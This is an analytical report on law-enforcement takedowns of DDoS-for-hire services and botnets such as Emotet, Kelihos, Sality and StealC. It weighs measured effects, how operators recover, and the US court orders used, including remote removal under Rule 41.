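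On 19 December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied traffic at two internet providers and a major internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. It compared daily traffic in the 30 and 40 days before and after the seizures. At the smaller provider, requests to time servers, a common type of reflector, fell to between 27% and 40% of their previous level. Requests to memcached servers, another type, fell to between 5% and 7%. But traffic from reflectors to victims did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of systems under attack.

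This is puzzling, since fewer requests should produce fewer replies. Kopp and colleagues conclude that the reflectors stayed online and other attackers could keep using them. That explains how attacks could continue, but not why requests fell so far while attacks did not.

The way the study counted attacks may be part of the answer. To avoid false alarms, it counted a system as under attack only if the system received more than 1 gigabit per second from more than 10 reflectors. The ordinary attacks that the researchers had earlier bought against their own network averaged 1.44 gigabits per second. In the attacks that used time servers, only about 19% of the traffic arrived through the exchange's direct connections between networks. At that share, an ordinary attack would have measured about 0.3 gigabits per second at the exchange, which is below the threshold. The seizures could therefore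 have reduced small attacks without changing the number of systems counted. Some of the missing requests may also have been scans for usable reflectors. Neither explanation is complete, because total traffic from reflectors to victims did not fall significantly either.

Collier and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Vu and colleagues, found a significant drop in attacks for several weeks after the same seizures. Their data on reflected attacks came from honeypots, decoy servers that pose as reflectors and record the requests they receive. Kopp and colleagues also found a fall in requests, so the two studies' measurements are closer than their conclusions suggest.

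At least one booter operator had a replacement domain ready before the FBI's seizure. Kopp and colleagues had bought attacks from this booter, and its new domain had been registered in June 2018 but not used until the seizure. Three days later, the new domain was among the million most popular websites in the Alexa ranking. The researchers' old login still worked there.

### The 2022 and 2023 seizures

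Four years later, police tried again on a larger scale. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American authorities charged six people, and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old operator. A second wave of seizures on 5 May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters. Nine of those booters had already lost domains in the first wave.

Some of the researchers on Vu's team had helped police monitor and rank booters before the first wave. The team then measured the results using two years of attack data from four sources. Two were honeypot networks, Hopscotch and AmpPot. NETSCOUT, a company that protects networks against DDoS attacks, supplied alerts from its customers. The fourth source was the attack counts that booters published, which the team recorded by visiting 207 sites every Monday.

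Their model estimates each effect as a coefficient. If the model has the usual logarithmic form, the first-wave coefficient of −0.499 in the Hopscotch data means that attacks were at e^−0.499, or about 61%, of the level predicted by the trend and the season, a fall of 39%. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way. UDP is the internet protocol that most reflection attacks exploit, and TCP attacks mostly use other methods.

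| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopscotch | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39%* | +27% | −37%* |
| AmpPot | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43%* | −33% | +24% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16%* | +3% | −18%* |
| NETSCOUT, TCP | 300,000 → 240,000 | −1% | +3% | −20%* |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million → 45 million | −13%* | 0% | −9% |

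\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The first-wave figures may overstate the effect of the takedown. In two of the four sources, attacks fell by about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown (last column), as they did after the first wave. Police tend to act before Christmas because they expect more gaming and more attacks over the holidays, but Vu and colleagues note that declines around Christmas are also common. They treat the first-wave estimate as an upper bound because it may include a seasonal decline.

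Still, the takedown probably had some effect. In the NETSCOUT data, UDP and TCP attacks fell by similar amounts at Christmas 2021. A year later, UDP attacks fell by 16% and TCP attacks by only 1% relative to the model. A takedown of booters might explain the difference, since many of them rely on UDP, but a general holiday lull would not.

The effect lasted at most about six weeks. In the Hopscotch data, attacks rebounded in February 2023 and rose above their previous level. Vu and colleagues chose the length of the effect partly by testing which start and end dates fitted best. This is reasonable when nobody knows in advance how long an effect will last, but it makes a statistically significant result easier to obtain and the six-week figure less exact.

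None of the sources shows a significant effect from the second wave. AmpPot's estimate is compatible with anything from a 58% fall to a 9% rise. The NETSCOUT data on UDP attacks and the booters' own counts are more precise and make a fall of much more than 10% unlikely.

### Where the services and customers went

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned. Half of the 25 that did were back within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours. The median time between registering a new domain and having a working site fell from eight hours to two, so most of the delay in the second wave came before the operator registered a domain. Some operators waited days to see what the police would do.

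An automated controller could shorten that delay, but it would still have to win customers back. The domains seized in the first wave had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Traffic to the replacements levelled off at about 5,000 visits a day, even though most of the new names closely resembled the old ones. Customers usually had to learn the new name from the booter's Telegram channel. A major directory of booters had shut itself down, and search engines were showing fewer booters.

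Police also tried to make customers suspicious of any booters they found. The NCA set up fake booters that registered visitors and then warned them about the law. These sites received about 7,000 visits in the two months around the first wave, but traffic fell away within about a week of its peak.

Visits to the seized services stayed low while attacks recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves. New, smaller booters also opened, although none gained a large share of the market. This differed from 2018, when the big booters took over the business of those that police had seized. Customers did look for other services, since a quarter of the internet addresses that reached one seized site also reached another. Vu and colleagues could not follow these people to the booters that remained open, so displacement is a plausible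 explanation for the recovery, but they did not observe it directly.

Counting website visits also misses some of the demand, because larger booters sell attack capacity to smaller ones, whose software sends orders automatically. Months after the first wave, software using a single account was still sending hundreds of attack requests a day to a service that police had seized. The researchers think the account probably belonged to a reseller who had not noticed the seizure.

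The campaign may have had slower effects that a count of weekly attacks would not show. Vu and colleagues found that users of Hack Forums, a popular forum for low-level cybercrime, expressed more fear of arrest than in earlier research and claimed less often that booters were legal. Some operators said they were leaving the business, and one offered the source code for sale. Several other booters had closed voluntarily in the weeks before the first wave.

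### Whether the results apply to botnets

The booter studies are a poor guide to how long a botnet will stay down. A booter's domain name mainly serves to attract customers. If police seize it, the operator can open another site within hours and use the same reflectors as before. A botnet's domain name may be the operator's only connection to the bots. In about half of the 45 botnets that rza examined, the malware had no backup way to reach the operator. The operator of such a botnet cannot regain control by announcing a new domain name on Telegram, because the bots will not receive the announcement. Seizing all of its domains should therefore do more lasting damage than seizing a booter's.

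The word "seizure" also covers different actions. Ife and colleagues associate longer-lasting effects with physically seizing a botnet's infrastructure. The FBI's booter operations mainly took domain names, so their short-lived effect does not contradict the spam study's finding about seizures.

The results probably carry over better to the business around a botnet. Malware as a service also has paying customers who can switch to a competitor, and its operators can keep spare domains. But police believe that many booter customers are minors, and few visitors to the seized sites hid their IP addresses. Warnings and advertisements may well deter such people but have little influence on a professional ransomware group.

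The figure of six weeks appears in both the spam study and the study of the 2022 seizures, but there is no obvious reason why spam and DDoS attacks should recover at the same speed. This coincidence is not a good basis for planning the next police action for the seventh week.

### Blind spots

Every study misses part of the infrastructure. Honeypots record requests to reflectors but not floods that an attacker sends directly to a victim. NETSCOUT receives only alerts of medium or high severity, which a typical booter attack of five to ten minutes may not trigger. The Symantec records contained almost no Dyre downloads, so Ife and colleagues studied Upatre even though police had targeted Dyre. Operators may also keep reserve servers that no sensor detects until they are in use.

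Overlapping interventions make the effect of a takedown hard to isolate, even when the measurements are good. Around the first wave of booter seizures, police were also making arrests, running fake sites and buying advertisements, while network operators were trying to block traffic with the forged addresses that reflection attacks depend on. The regression can estimate how far attacks fell in those weeks, but not how much each cause contributed. Repeated actions against the same malware, like those against StealC in June and November 2026, make this harder still, because the period after one takedown is also the baseline for measuring the next.

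These studies cover few cases. Nadji and colleagues reviewed three takedowns in detail, Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations, and the booter studies examined one wave of seizures in 2018 and two in 2022–23. Millions of attack records can make the estimate for one takedown more precise, but they do not increase the number of takedowns studied.

The targets are not typical either. Police chose the largest booters for the first wave, and Ife and colleagues warn that the botnets they studied may differ from those that nobody tries to take down. If police tend to act when a network is unusually active, its activity will often decline afterwards anyway, and a before-and-after comparison will overstate the effect of the takedown. But the largest networks may also have the most money and experience to rebuild with, which would make takedowns look less effective than they would be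 against an ordinary network. Researchers could test both possibilities by following networks of similar size that police considered but left alone, if police shared the list.

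## What individual operations show about success and failure

Attack counts can show that a takedown's effect faded, but they rarely show why one network came back and another did not. Case histories can suggest reasons, although no one can test them by rerunning an operation with one thing changed.

| Operation | What defenders took | Every control path at once? | Bots cleaned? | Arrests | What followed |
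| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelihos (spam), March 2012 | Bots' lists of peers | Yes, for that version | No | None | New version within a day |
| Kelihos, April 2017 | Peer lists and domains | Yes | No | The operator | No return |
| Necurs (spam), March 2020 | Current and future domains | Domains only | Partly, through internet providers | None | No significant return |
| Emotet (malware delivery), January 2021 | Several hundred servers | Yes | Yes, in April 2021 | Action against two alleged administrators | Back in November 2021 |
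| Aisuru and Kimwolf (DDoS), March 2026 | C2 servers | Unclear | No general cleaning | Alleged Kimwolf operator, two months later | Conflicting evidence |
| StealC (password theft), June 2026 | Servers and domains | No | Partly | None known | Rebuilt, then hit again in November |
| Sality (malware delivery), August 2026 | Peer lists and domains | Apparently | No | None | Too recent to judge |

Emotet's takedown did well by almost every measure, but the botnet returned in less than ten months. Necurs stayed down even though police arrested nobody and many of the computers in it were still infected.

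### Kelihos, Necurs and Emotet

Kelihos was a peer-to-peer botnet that sent spam and stole passwords. After Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky disrupted the first version in September 2011, a second version grew to more than 100,000 machines. In March 2012 Kaspersky, CrowdStrike and other researchers fed its bots false lists of peers, and the operator lost those bots. But a third version was spreading within a day, because the operator could infect new machines without needing the old ones. A CrowdStrike researcher disabled the third version live at a security conference in February 2013, but Kelihos returned again.

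The Kelihos botnet ended in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested Peter Levashov, a Russian on holiday in Barcelona, while the FBI and its partners poisoned the botnet's peer lists and redirected its domains. Levashov later pleaded guilty in the United States. Kelihos most likely stayed down because of the arrest, since similar technical operations without one had failed in 2012 and 2013.

Necurs is a weaker example of success than it appears, because its control servers had already been largely inactive for about a year before the takedown. In March 2020 Microsoft and partners in 35 countries moved against the more than six million domains they predicted its DGA would produce over the next 25 months. Necurs had infected about nine million computers over its lifetime, and it never returned on anything like that scale. The takedown probably prevented a revival, though a determined operator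 might still have found a way to reach the bots through the botnet's peer-to-peer backup.

Emotet spread through email and installed other criminals' malware for a fee. In January 2021 police in eight countries took control of its servers, and Ukrainian police took action against two people who had allegedly kept the servers running. Police then used the botnet's update system to replace the malware on infected computers with a version that removed itself on 25 April.

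That November, computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot, began to download a new version of Emotet. Emotet had once delivered TrickBot to its victims in the same way. TrickBot had survived a takedown attempt by Microsoft and its partners in October 2020, three months before the Emotet operation. Police had removed nearly everything that belonged to Emotet, but the group's business partners were still operating.

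### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the devices left behind

A successful takedown can also free devices for a rival botnet to infect. In August 2025 American authorities took control of Rapper Bot, a DDoS botnet of up to 95,000 household devices, and charged an Oregon man with running it. The devices were still vulnerable, and the rival botnet Aisuru reportedly took over a large share of them.

Aisuru grew into one of the largest DDoS botnets, and an offshoot called Kimwolf spread even faster. Kimwolf infected devices that a home router would normally shield from the internet, such as digital photo frames and webcams. It could reach them because residential proxy networks already had software inside the same homes. According to Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet*, Kimwolf infected more than a million devices, its operators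 rented them to other criminals, and some victims of its attacks lost more than $1 million each.

On 19 March 2026 authorities seized the C2 infrastructure of four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. All four had been competing for the same devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026). Hitting them together made sense after Rapper Bot because it kept any of the four from absorbing another's bots, though it did not stop a fifth botnet from doing so.

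In April the authorities seized services behind 45 DDoS-for-hire platforms, at least one of which had worked with Kimwolf. In May, Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa whom American prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. The journalist Brian Krebs had named him in February. Public exposure evidently did not stop the person behind Kimwolf, who, according to KrebsOnSecurity, continued to threaten researchers afterwards and claimed responsibility for at least two swatting attacks, hoax emergency calls that send armed police to someone's home.

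The evidence on what happened after the March seizure is mixed. In June, CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported that eliminating the two botnets had not improved the DDoS situation in Russia. A month later, the network operator Arelion attributed about a third of the DDoS traffic on its global network to Aisuru and put the botnet at more than 500,000 devices, according to Tarre's *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (2026). That would be a serious failure if all the traffic came after March, but if the data also cover earlier months, Aisuru could have produced most of it before the seizure.

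By September the number of DDoS attacks may have been falling while individual attacks grew more intense. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, credits police with some effect but attributes the greater intensity to very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers. A cloud server usually has a much faster connection than a web camera, so an attacker who switches from cameras to servers needs fewer machines. A count of infected household devices would not show that switch.

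### Sality's two networks

Each Sality bot kept a list of super peers, which were infected machines that other bots could reach over the open internet. Every 40 minutes, it checked whether they were still online. CrowdStrike used these checks to make the bots replace the real super peers with its sinkholes, according to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026). Most bots were behind a firewall or home router that prevented direct contact, so the researchers waited for these bots to contact them.

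The operator ran two Sality networks with incompatible protocols and different encryption keys, so CrowdStrike had to understand both. Investigators seized the domains that held Sality's malware files. Otherwise, a bot with old instructions might have fetched new malware from them during the changeover. According to The Brussels Times (2026), the partners held weekly calls in the run-up to the operation, and Europol had supported work against the botnet since 2017.

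Kapko (2026) reports in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that CrowdStrike called the Sality botnet irrecoverable. That may be true of the bots the operation cut off, but the operator, whom authorities have not publicly identified, is still free. Martin (2026) notes in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that it is unclear whether the operation will prevent an attempt to rebuild. The second Kelihos takedown also isolated bots by poisoning their peer lists, and the operator made more bots.

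Sality's malware can also spread without its operator. It attaches itself to program files and infects new machines when people copy those files, so infections kept renewing themselves, according to TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*. Old infected files on USB sticks and shared drives will probably keep causing new infections. If newly infected machines start with outdated lists of peers, defenders will have to keep control of the addresses on those lists for as long as the files circulate.

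A better reason to expect Sality to stay down is that its operator appears to have little to gain from rebuilding it. The botnet had shrunk from as many as a million machines at its peak to about 15,000. CrowdStrike estimated that the operator had stolen at least $150,000 over eight years through its cryptocurrency theft program, or about $19,000 a year, though other payloads may have brought in more.

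### StealC and the strategy of Operation Endgame

Ransomware attacks often depend on several criminal services. One group infects websites, another sells malware that gets into visitors' computers, a third sells a program that steals passwords, and a ransomware group buys the access. On its website, Operation Endgame describes the June 2026 action as a shift from individual threats to this whole "assembly line". That slightly overstates the change, because the campaign had already struck several kinds of malware at once in May and November 2025. But the June targets were unusually closely connected.

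SocGholish used hacked websites to trick visitors into installing malware. Many of the sites belonged to small businesses such as restaurants and car repair shops, according to CyberInsider. Amadey gained access to computers and installed further malware, and StealC stole passwords, though the order could vary. Researchers at IBM and Proofpoint built a program that imitated a StealC bot, so that criminals would send it whatever they sent to real victims. In one case StealC fetched another loader, which fetched ransomware, Help Net Security reported.

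Microsoft argued that attackers find it harder to launch attacks, expand them and recover when defenders disrupt several parts of their operation together. It also said that an AI product it sells made the investigation faster. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*, Microsoft claimed that investigators asked the system about the malware in plain English and got results in minutes that had previously taken hours or days.

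| Action | Malware | Servers | Domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 | StealC and Amadey | 296 | 66 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish | 30\* | 76\* |
| June 2026 | **Total** | **326** | **142** |
| November 2026 | Gootloader | 14 | 218 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT | 120 | 39 |
| November 2026 | StealC | 102 | None listed |
| November 2026 | **Total** | **235** | **257** |

\* Inferred by subtraction.

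Help Net Security attributes the June totals to StealC and Amadey alone, but IBM's *StealC you later* gives the lower figures for those two. The difference is 30 servers and 76 domains, which add up to the 106 "servers and domains" that authorities reported for SocGholish, so the June totals almost certainly cover all three. In November the individual server counts add up to 236 rather than 235, perhaps because one server supported two kinds of malware.

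StealC's operators had returned by moving part of their network to Virtualine, a bulletproof hosting provider. Authorities shut Virtualine down in late October 2026, and on 9–11 November police took StealC's 102 servers. The November action brought no arrests, criminal charges or cryptocurrency seizures, according to *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026).

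StealC's seller may already have had a successor to it before the November action. *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the seller was offering a new product, Stadia RAT, two weeks earlier. Stadia RAT reused code and combined password theft with hidden remote control of the victim's desktop. A follow-up that counted only StealC servers would miss any customers who moved to Stadia RAT.

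Gootloader also served the same criminal market. Its operators placed fake legal documents on hacked websites, and the malware they delivered led to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million since 2018, according to the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Authorities cleaned 681 websites, and Dutch police are still investigating the main suspect. The cleanup should slow new infections for a while, but attackers can hack a site again unless its owner fixes whatever let them in.

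### What the announcements count

Agencies announce a takedown within days, before they can know how long the effect will last, so their press releases report how many servers they seized. Operation Endgame took down more than 300 servers in May 2025 (Eurojust, *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants*, 2025) and 1,025 in November 2025 (Dissent, *End of the game for cybercrime infrastructure*, 2025). The figures for June and November 2026 were 326 and 235. These counts don't show whether the campaign was succeeding, because a falling count might mean that criminals had fewer servers, that they hid them better, or that police chose smaller targets.

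Even for one network, StealC, the published server counts do not show whether it came back smaller, larger or the same size. Police took 102 StealC servers in November, but the June figure of 296 also includes Amadey's servers.

Victim numbers are no more reliable as a measure of success. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, attributes the November data to 6.4 million victims. Martin reports 6.4 million logins from more than 40,000 victims, an average of at most 160 each. The Justice Department says that Gootloader infected at least 25,000 computers, while Presse Augsburg reports that investigators believe it infected millions. The police recovered copies of the stolen passwords, but they cannot recover the copies that criminals have already sold, so each password remains useful to a thief until its owner changes it.

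A better announcement would come a year later and report how many machines still carried the malware, how many control servers were active and how many new victims had appeared. Shadowserver and the security companies involved already collect much of this information, but the agencies have less reason to publish it if the results are disappointing.

### Cutting every path at once

An operator can regain control of the bots if a takedown misses a single control path. The same can happen if there is a delay between seizures, since an operator who notices the first can move the bots before the next. The Sality operation attacked the peer lists and the download domains together to guard against both risks.

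But cutting all of a botnet's command channels at once only separates the operator from the existing bots. This worked against the second version of Kelihos and against Emotet, but both operations rebuilt with new infections. The completeness of a takedown therefore explains whether existing bots stay disconnected much better than it explains whether the operators return.

A complete takedown of StealC was difficult from the start because each customer installed the control panel on their own server, so no single server controlled every bot. According to CyberInsider, the security company ESET identified 73 separate groups of StealC infrastructure and 53 for Amadey, each apparently run by a different customer. The groups had nearly 200 active control servers in total, or fewer than two each on average. A customer who still had the installer might have needed to rent only one new machine to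 resume control.

IBM and Proofpoint looked for those servers by gathering as many samples of the malware as they could from their own systems, partners who shared samples, and public collections. They could still miss a customer who infected few people or whose malware nobody had captured. ESET's finding seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that StealC and Amadey relied on the same infrastructure. Both may be right if many customers bought the two products and ran them together, but no server connected all the customers.

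The events of autumn 2026 are weak evidence that a takedown does not have to hit every target at the same time. Virtualine went offline about two weeks before the action against StealC, which gave StealC's operators a clear warning, but police still found 102 servers to seize. They may have learned of some of these servers through Virtualine, in which case seizing the supplier first helped.

### Arrests and safe havens

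Kelihos is the best case for making arrests, because it depended heavily on one person and ended when police caught him. But action against two alleged Emotet administrators left people who could rebuild the network, and other criminals restored contact with Bredolab's bots within days of its takedown. An arrest seems most likely to end a network when the suspect is the only person who has the skills, the passwords and the business contacts. A malware service with developers, support staff and dozens of customers is less likely to have such a person.

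Necurs shows that arrests are not essential either. An operator may give up because the business is no longer profitable or another scheme pays better, and from outside this looks the same as a successful takedown.

Safe havens help explain which operators police can reach. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a suspect who stays there is largely out of reach of the police forces involved in these operations. Levashov lived in Russia and was arrested only because he travelled to Spain. CrowdStrike believes Sality's operators are in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia, and nobody has announced an arrest. Butler lived in Canada, which works closely with American investigators, and he was arrested about six weeks after American prosecutors secretly charged him.

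Bulletproof hosting shelters servers rather than people. When authorities disrupted Lumma, another rented password stealer, in May 2025, its operators quickly moved to new hosting providers. By February 2026 it was active on a large scale again, according to Infobae's *LummaStealer resurge tras su desmantelamiento* (2026). The loss of Virtualine deprived StealC of only one such host. It will take at least another year to see whether authorities can close these hosts faster than criminals find new ones.

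### Cleaning devices and removing the weakness

Cleaning infected devices prevents a returning operator or a rival from reusing them. The clearest example of what happens without cleaning is the transfer of devices from Rapper Bot to Aisuru. Cleaning does not always prevent a botnet from returning, however. Police had cleaned Emotet's old bots months before its new version appeared.

On household devices, the weakness that allowed the infection is a better target than the malware, which is often easy to remove. Restarting a router or camera may clear the malware, but the weakness remains, and another botnet can infect the device within minutes of its coming back online. If the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, the owner may be unable to fix the weakness.

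Kimwolf offers some support for this. KrebsOnSecurity reports that its growth slowed before police had seized any of its servers, after Synthient, a small security company, helped close the weakness that had let it spread so quickly. A fix at a proxy company also protects its users' devices against the rivals that copied Kimwolf's method, and it requires no list of infected machines or access to people's homes. But it depends on companies that may earn money from the access they are being asked to restrict.

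### Reputation among customers

A malware service needs its customers' trust. Customers may fear that police have their names, or that the service will disappear after they have paid. IBM predicted in June that StealC's reputation would suffer and that it would lose customers. Those customers had good reason to worry, because the control panels on the seized servers stored the data they had stolen and records of their victims. Investigators also exploited the panel's flaw during the operation.

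The events since June do not settle whether IBM was right. The 102 servers seized in November suggest that many customers stayed or returned. The launch of Stadia RAT could mean that the seller wanted to abandon a damaged name, but software businesses also release new products when sales are good. ESET could test the prediction by recounting StealC's customer groups and comparing the total with the 73 it found before the takedown. If most had disappeared, that would suggest reputation matters. If they had moved to Stadia RAT or another stealer, the takedown would have hurt one seller's brand but done little for victims.

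Lumma's recovery is evidence against relying on damage to a service's reputation. Its takedown received worldwide publicity, and Microsoft and several governments took part, yet criminals were using it widely again within nine months. Reputation may matter more where customers have good alternatives, but damaging one service's reputation is then also more likely to send them to another.

### Whether repeated disruption is worthwhile

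Even if few takedowns last, police can still try to make the business more expensive to run. Each takedown interrupts the operators' income and forces them to rent servers, replace lost bots and reassure customers. CrowdStrike said after the Sality operation that it wanted to impose costs that would make such businesses untenable. Martin reports that after the second StealC action, Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's federal police, argued that operators who rebuild leave new leads, giving investigators another chance to find them.

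Even a short interruption may benefit victims. If a password stealer is offline for a month, its customers cannot collect new passwords in that time unless they switch to another one. Police also get copies of stolen logins, and some owners change their passwords before anyone misuses them.

The counterargument is that partial disruption teaches operators which hosts cooperate with police, which servers investigators can find, and how quickly they need to recover. Emotet returned with different encryption, and booter operators got their replacement domains working faster after the second wave of seizures than after the first. Repeated operations may also remove the careless groups and leave the market to those that are hardest to catch.

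The faster operators recover, the more often police must act to keep a service offline. About 21 weeks passed between the two actions against StealC. If the operators had taken six weeks to recover from the first, the service would have been offline for 29% of that period. If experience cut recovery to two weeks, the share would fall to about 10%, and police would have to act every seven weeks to keep the service offline as much as before, which is too often for investigations that take months. An automated controller might shorten recovery in the same way without that experience, if the operators had spent the time repairing servers.

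Operators do not always learn from takedowns, though. Kelihos's operator kept using a peer-to-peer design that defenders had already defeated, and they defeated it again in 2013 and 2017. Defenders also gain experience. Tillmann Werner, the CrowdStrike researcher who disabled Kelihos in 2013, later worked on the Sality operation and described it to Reuters as the company's most complex botnet takeover.

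The case for repeated takedowns is strongest against operators with low profits, like Sality's, and against services that need weeks to recover. It is weaker against a business like StealC, because each customer has little to rebuild and the seller can offer the same code under another name. Endgame's strategy could make success more likely if losing a host, a loader and a password stealer in quick succession made each of them harder to replace. So far the clearest result is that StealC came back and police found it again. Comparing how long its first and second recoveries take will be better evidence of whether the strategy works than the server counts in either press release.

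## What court orders allow and where they stop

What a judge will allow partly determines how soon police can act again after a botnet returns. American courts issue three main kinds of order against botnets.

| Order | Who can ask for it | What it covers | Must the operator be known? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search or seizure warrant | Prosecutors | Domains, servers and data used in a crime | No |
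| Civil injunction | Companies or the government | Mainly domains and hosting, through the businesses that supply them | No, but someone must be the defendant |
| Remote-access warrant under Rule 41 | Prosecutors | Victims' own computers | No |

To get a warrant, prosecutors give a judge sworn evidence that someone probably committed a crime and that the property is connected with it. The *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* allow warrants for property used, or intended for use, in a crime. The owner need not be a suspect, which matters because operators rent most of their servers. According to the Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service*, prosecutors used such warrants to seize a few dozen domains from SocksEscort, a residential proxy network that ran on hacked routers. The domains were registered in the United States, so the orders did not depend on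 help from abroad.

Companies cannot apply for warrants, and the law forbids most of them from hacking into criminals' servers. They can instead sue and ask the judge for an injunction that registries, registrars and hosting companies carry out. Microsoft reported in *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) that it had filed around 40 such cases since 2008.

The suit against StealC and Amadey shows how quickly a court can act. According to the court papers listed in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the company filed a sealed complaint in Miami on 10 June 2026, and the judge issued a temporary restraining order the next day. Sealing the case kept the operators from learning about it while they could still move their domains. Microsoft made the case public on 24 June, and the court issued a preliminary injunction on 7 July. The defendants were "John Does 1–5", placeholders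 for people Microsoft could not name. The court let Microsoft notify them electronically, including through a public web page, and Microsoft can win by default if they do not answer within 21 days.

An injunction can also help against infrastructure that the operator has not set up yet. In some cases described in Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a court monitor oversees the order for years, so the company can act against new domains without starting again. One such arrangement, against a Chinese espionage group, lasted from December 2021 to June 2025.

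### Two malware families as one conspiracy

Microsoft based the June suit partly on the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law against organised crime. RICO covers people who run an enterprise through a pattern of crimes such as wire fraud, and it lets private victims sue them. The enterprise can be a loose group with a common purpose, and a member who handled only one part of the conspiracy can be liable for it.

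In the past Microsoft would have sued over StealC and Amadey separately. This time its lawyers argued that their shared infrastructure made them part of a single conspiracy. That let Microsoft bring one case, get one set of orders covering both, and sue what it called "complicit enablers". Only prosecutors can bring criminal charges, so although Microsoft says it used RICO to "charge" these people, a defendant who loses its suit faces an injunction and damages, not prison.

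Shared servers may show only that two groups rented from the same supplier. ESET's finding that dozens of customers ran separate StealC and Amadey networks fits that explanation at least as well as a conspiracy. The judge's orders do not settle whether the groups conspired, because a plaintiff can get a preliminary injunction by showing that it will probably win. The court papers Microsoft has published include none from a defendant, and an operator who came to Miami to contest the claim would risk arrest.

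In a suit over fraudulent code signing, also brought in 2026, Microsoft alleged direct sales between the defendants, which are better evidence of a conspiracy than a shared server. According to the legal blog internetcases, the company accused two unnamed people of creating more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts to obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy to Windows. They allegedly sold the certificates to the other two defendants, who used them to disguise malware.

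### From Coreflood to remote removal

In 2011 American officials took over the Coreflood botnet and sent commands to its victims' computers, which they had never done before. Criminals had used the Coreflood malware to record what people typed and steal their banking details, and it had infected more than two million computers. Officials used search warrants for command servers in five states, a seizure warrant for 29 domains, and a civil complaint against 13 John Does, according to *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (Wilde and Landi, 2024). Cowperthwait (2011), in *Cyber Law Tracker*, says the complaint relied on laws against wire fraud, bank fraud and the interception of communications. Those laws would have been a poor fit for a botnet used only for DDoS attacks.

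On 12 April a judge in Connecticut allowed the government to replace the operators' servers with its own and tell the bots to stop running Coreflood. The command left the malware on the disk, and the malware started again whenever the owner restarted the computer, so the government's server had to keep repeating the command. Officials would delete Coreflood only if the owner agreed in writing.

Eleven days later, the U.S. government filed its *Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), which covered the order's effect and the efforts to notify victims. The judge then extended the order, and the Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction* reported that the botnet had shrunk dramatically. But a stopped copy of the malware makes no connections, so a count of connections would have fallen even if Coreflood was still on the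 disk of every infected computer.

The next obstacle was that a magistrate judge could, with few exceptions, issue warrants only for property in the judge's own district, one of 94 in the United States. In 2015 the FBI seized a child-abuse website, kept it running for two weeks and used it to place tracking software on more than 1,300 visitors' devices. According to Wilde and Landi, some defendants successfully argued that the warrant did not cover devices outside the issuing judge's district. The Department of Justice also warned that botnets might become "too big to investigate" if agents had to apply to dozens of courts at once.

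A 2016 change to Rule 41 removed both obstacles. It let one judge authorise remote searches outside the district if someone had used technology to conceal where the information was, or if a hacker had damaged computers in five or more districts, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016). The second provision, which covers botnets, applies only to investigations under one part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets*.

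Officials have since gone much further than they did with Coreflood.

| Operation | What officials did on victims' machines | What they left to the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Stopped the malware | Deleting it |
| Emotet, 2021 | Replaced the malware with a police file | Removing any other malware |
| Hafnium (Chinese hackers), 2021 | Deleted backdoors from email servers | Installing Microsoft's security update |
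| Cyclops Blink (Russian military intelligence), 2022 | Copied the malware's settings, deleted it and blocked remote administration | Restoring remote administration |
| Moobot (Russian military intelligence), 2024 | Deleted the malware and changed firewall rules | Changing the default password |
| Hijacked TP-Link routers (Russian military intelligence), 2026 | Collected evidence, reset the routers and closed the intruders' way in | Updating or replacing the router |
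| Gootloader, 2026 | Deleted the malware from more than 100 servers | Securing the website |

The TP-Link operation, in April 2026, corrected router settings rather than removing ordinary malware. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings so that requests for website addresses went to its own servers. For selected targets, those servers gave the address of an imitation site, where the intruders collected passwords and emails. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, the FBI's commands made the routers take their settings from the internet provider again and kept the intruders from returning the same way.

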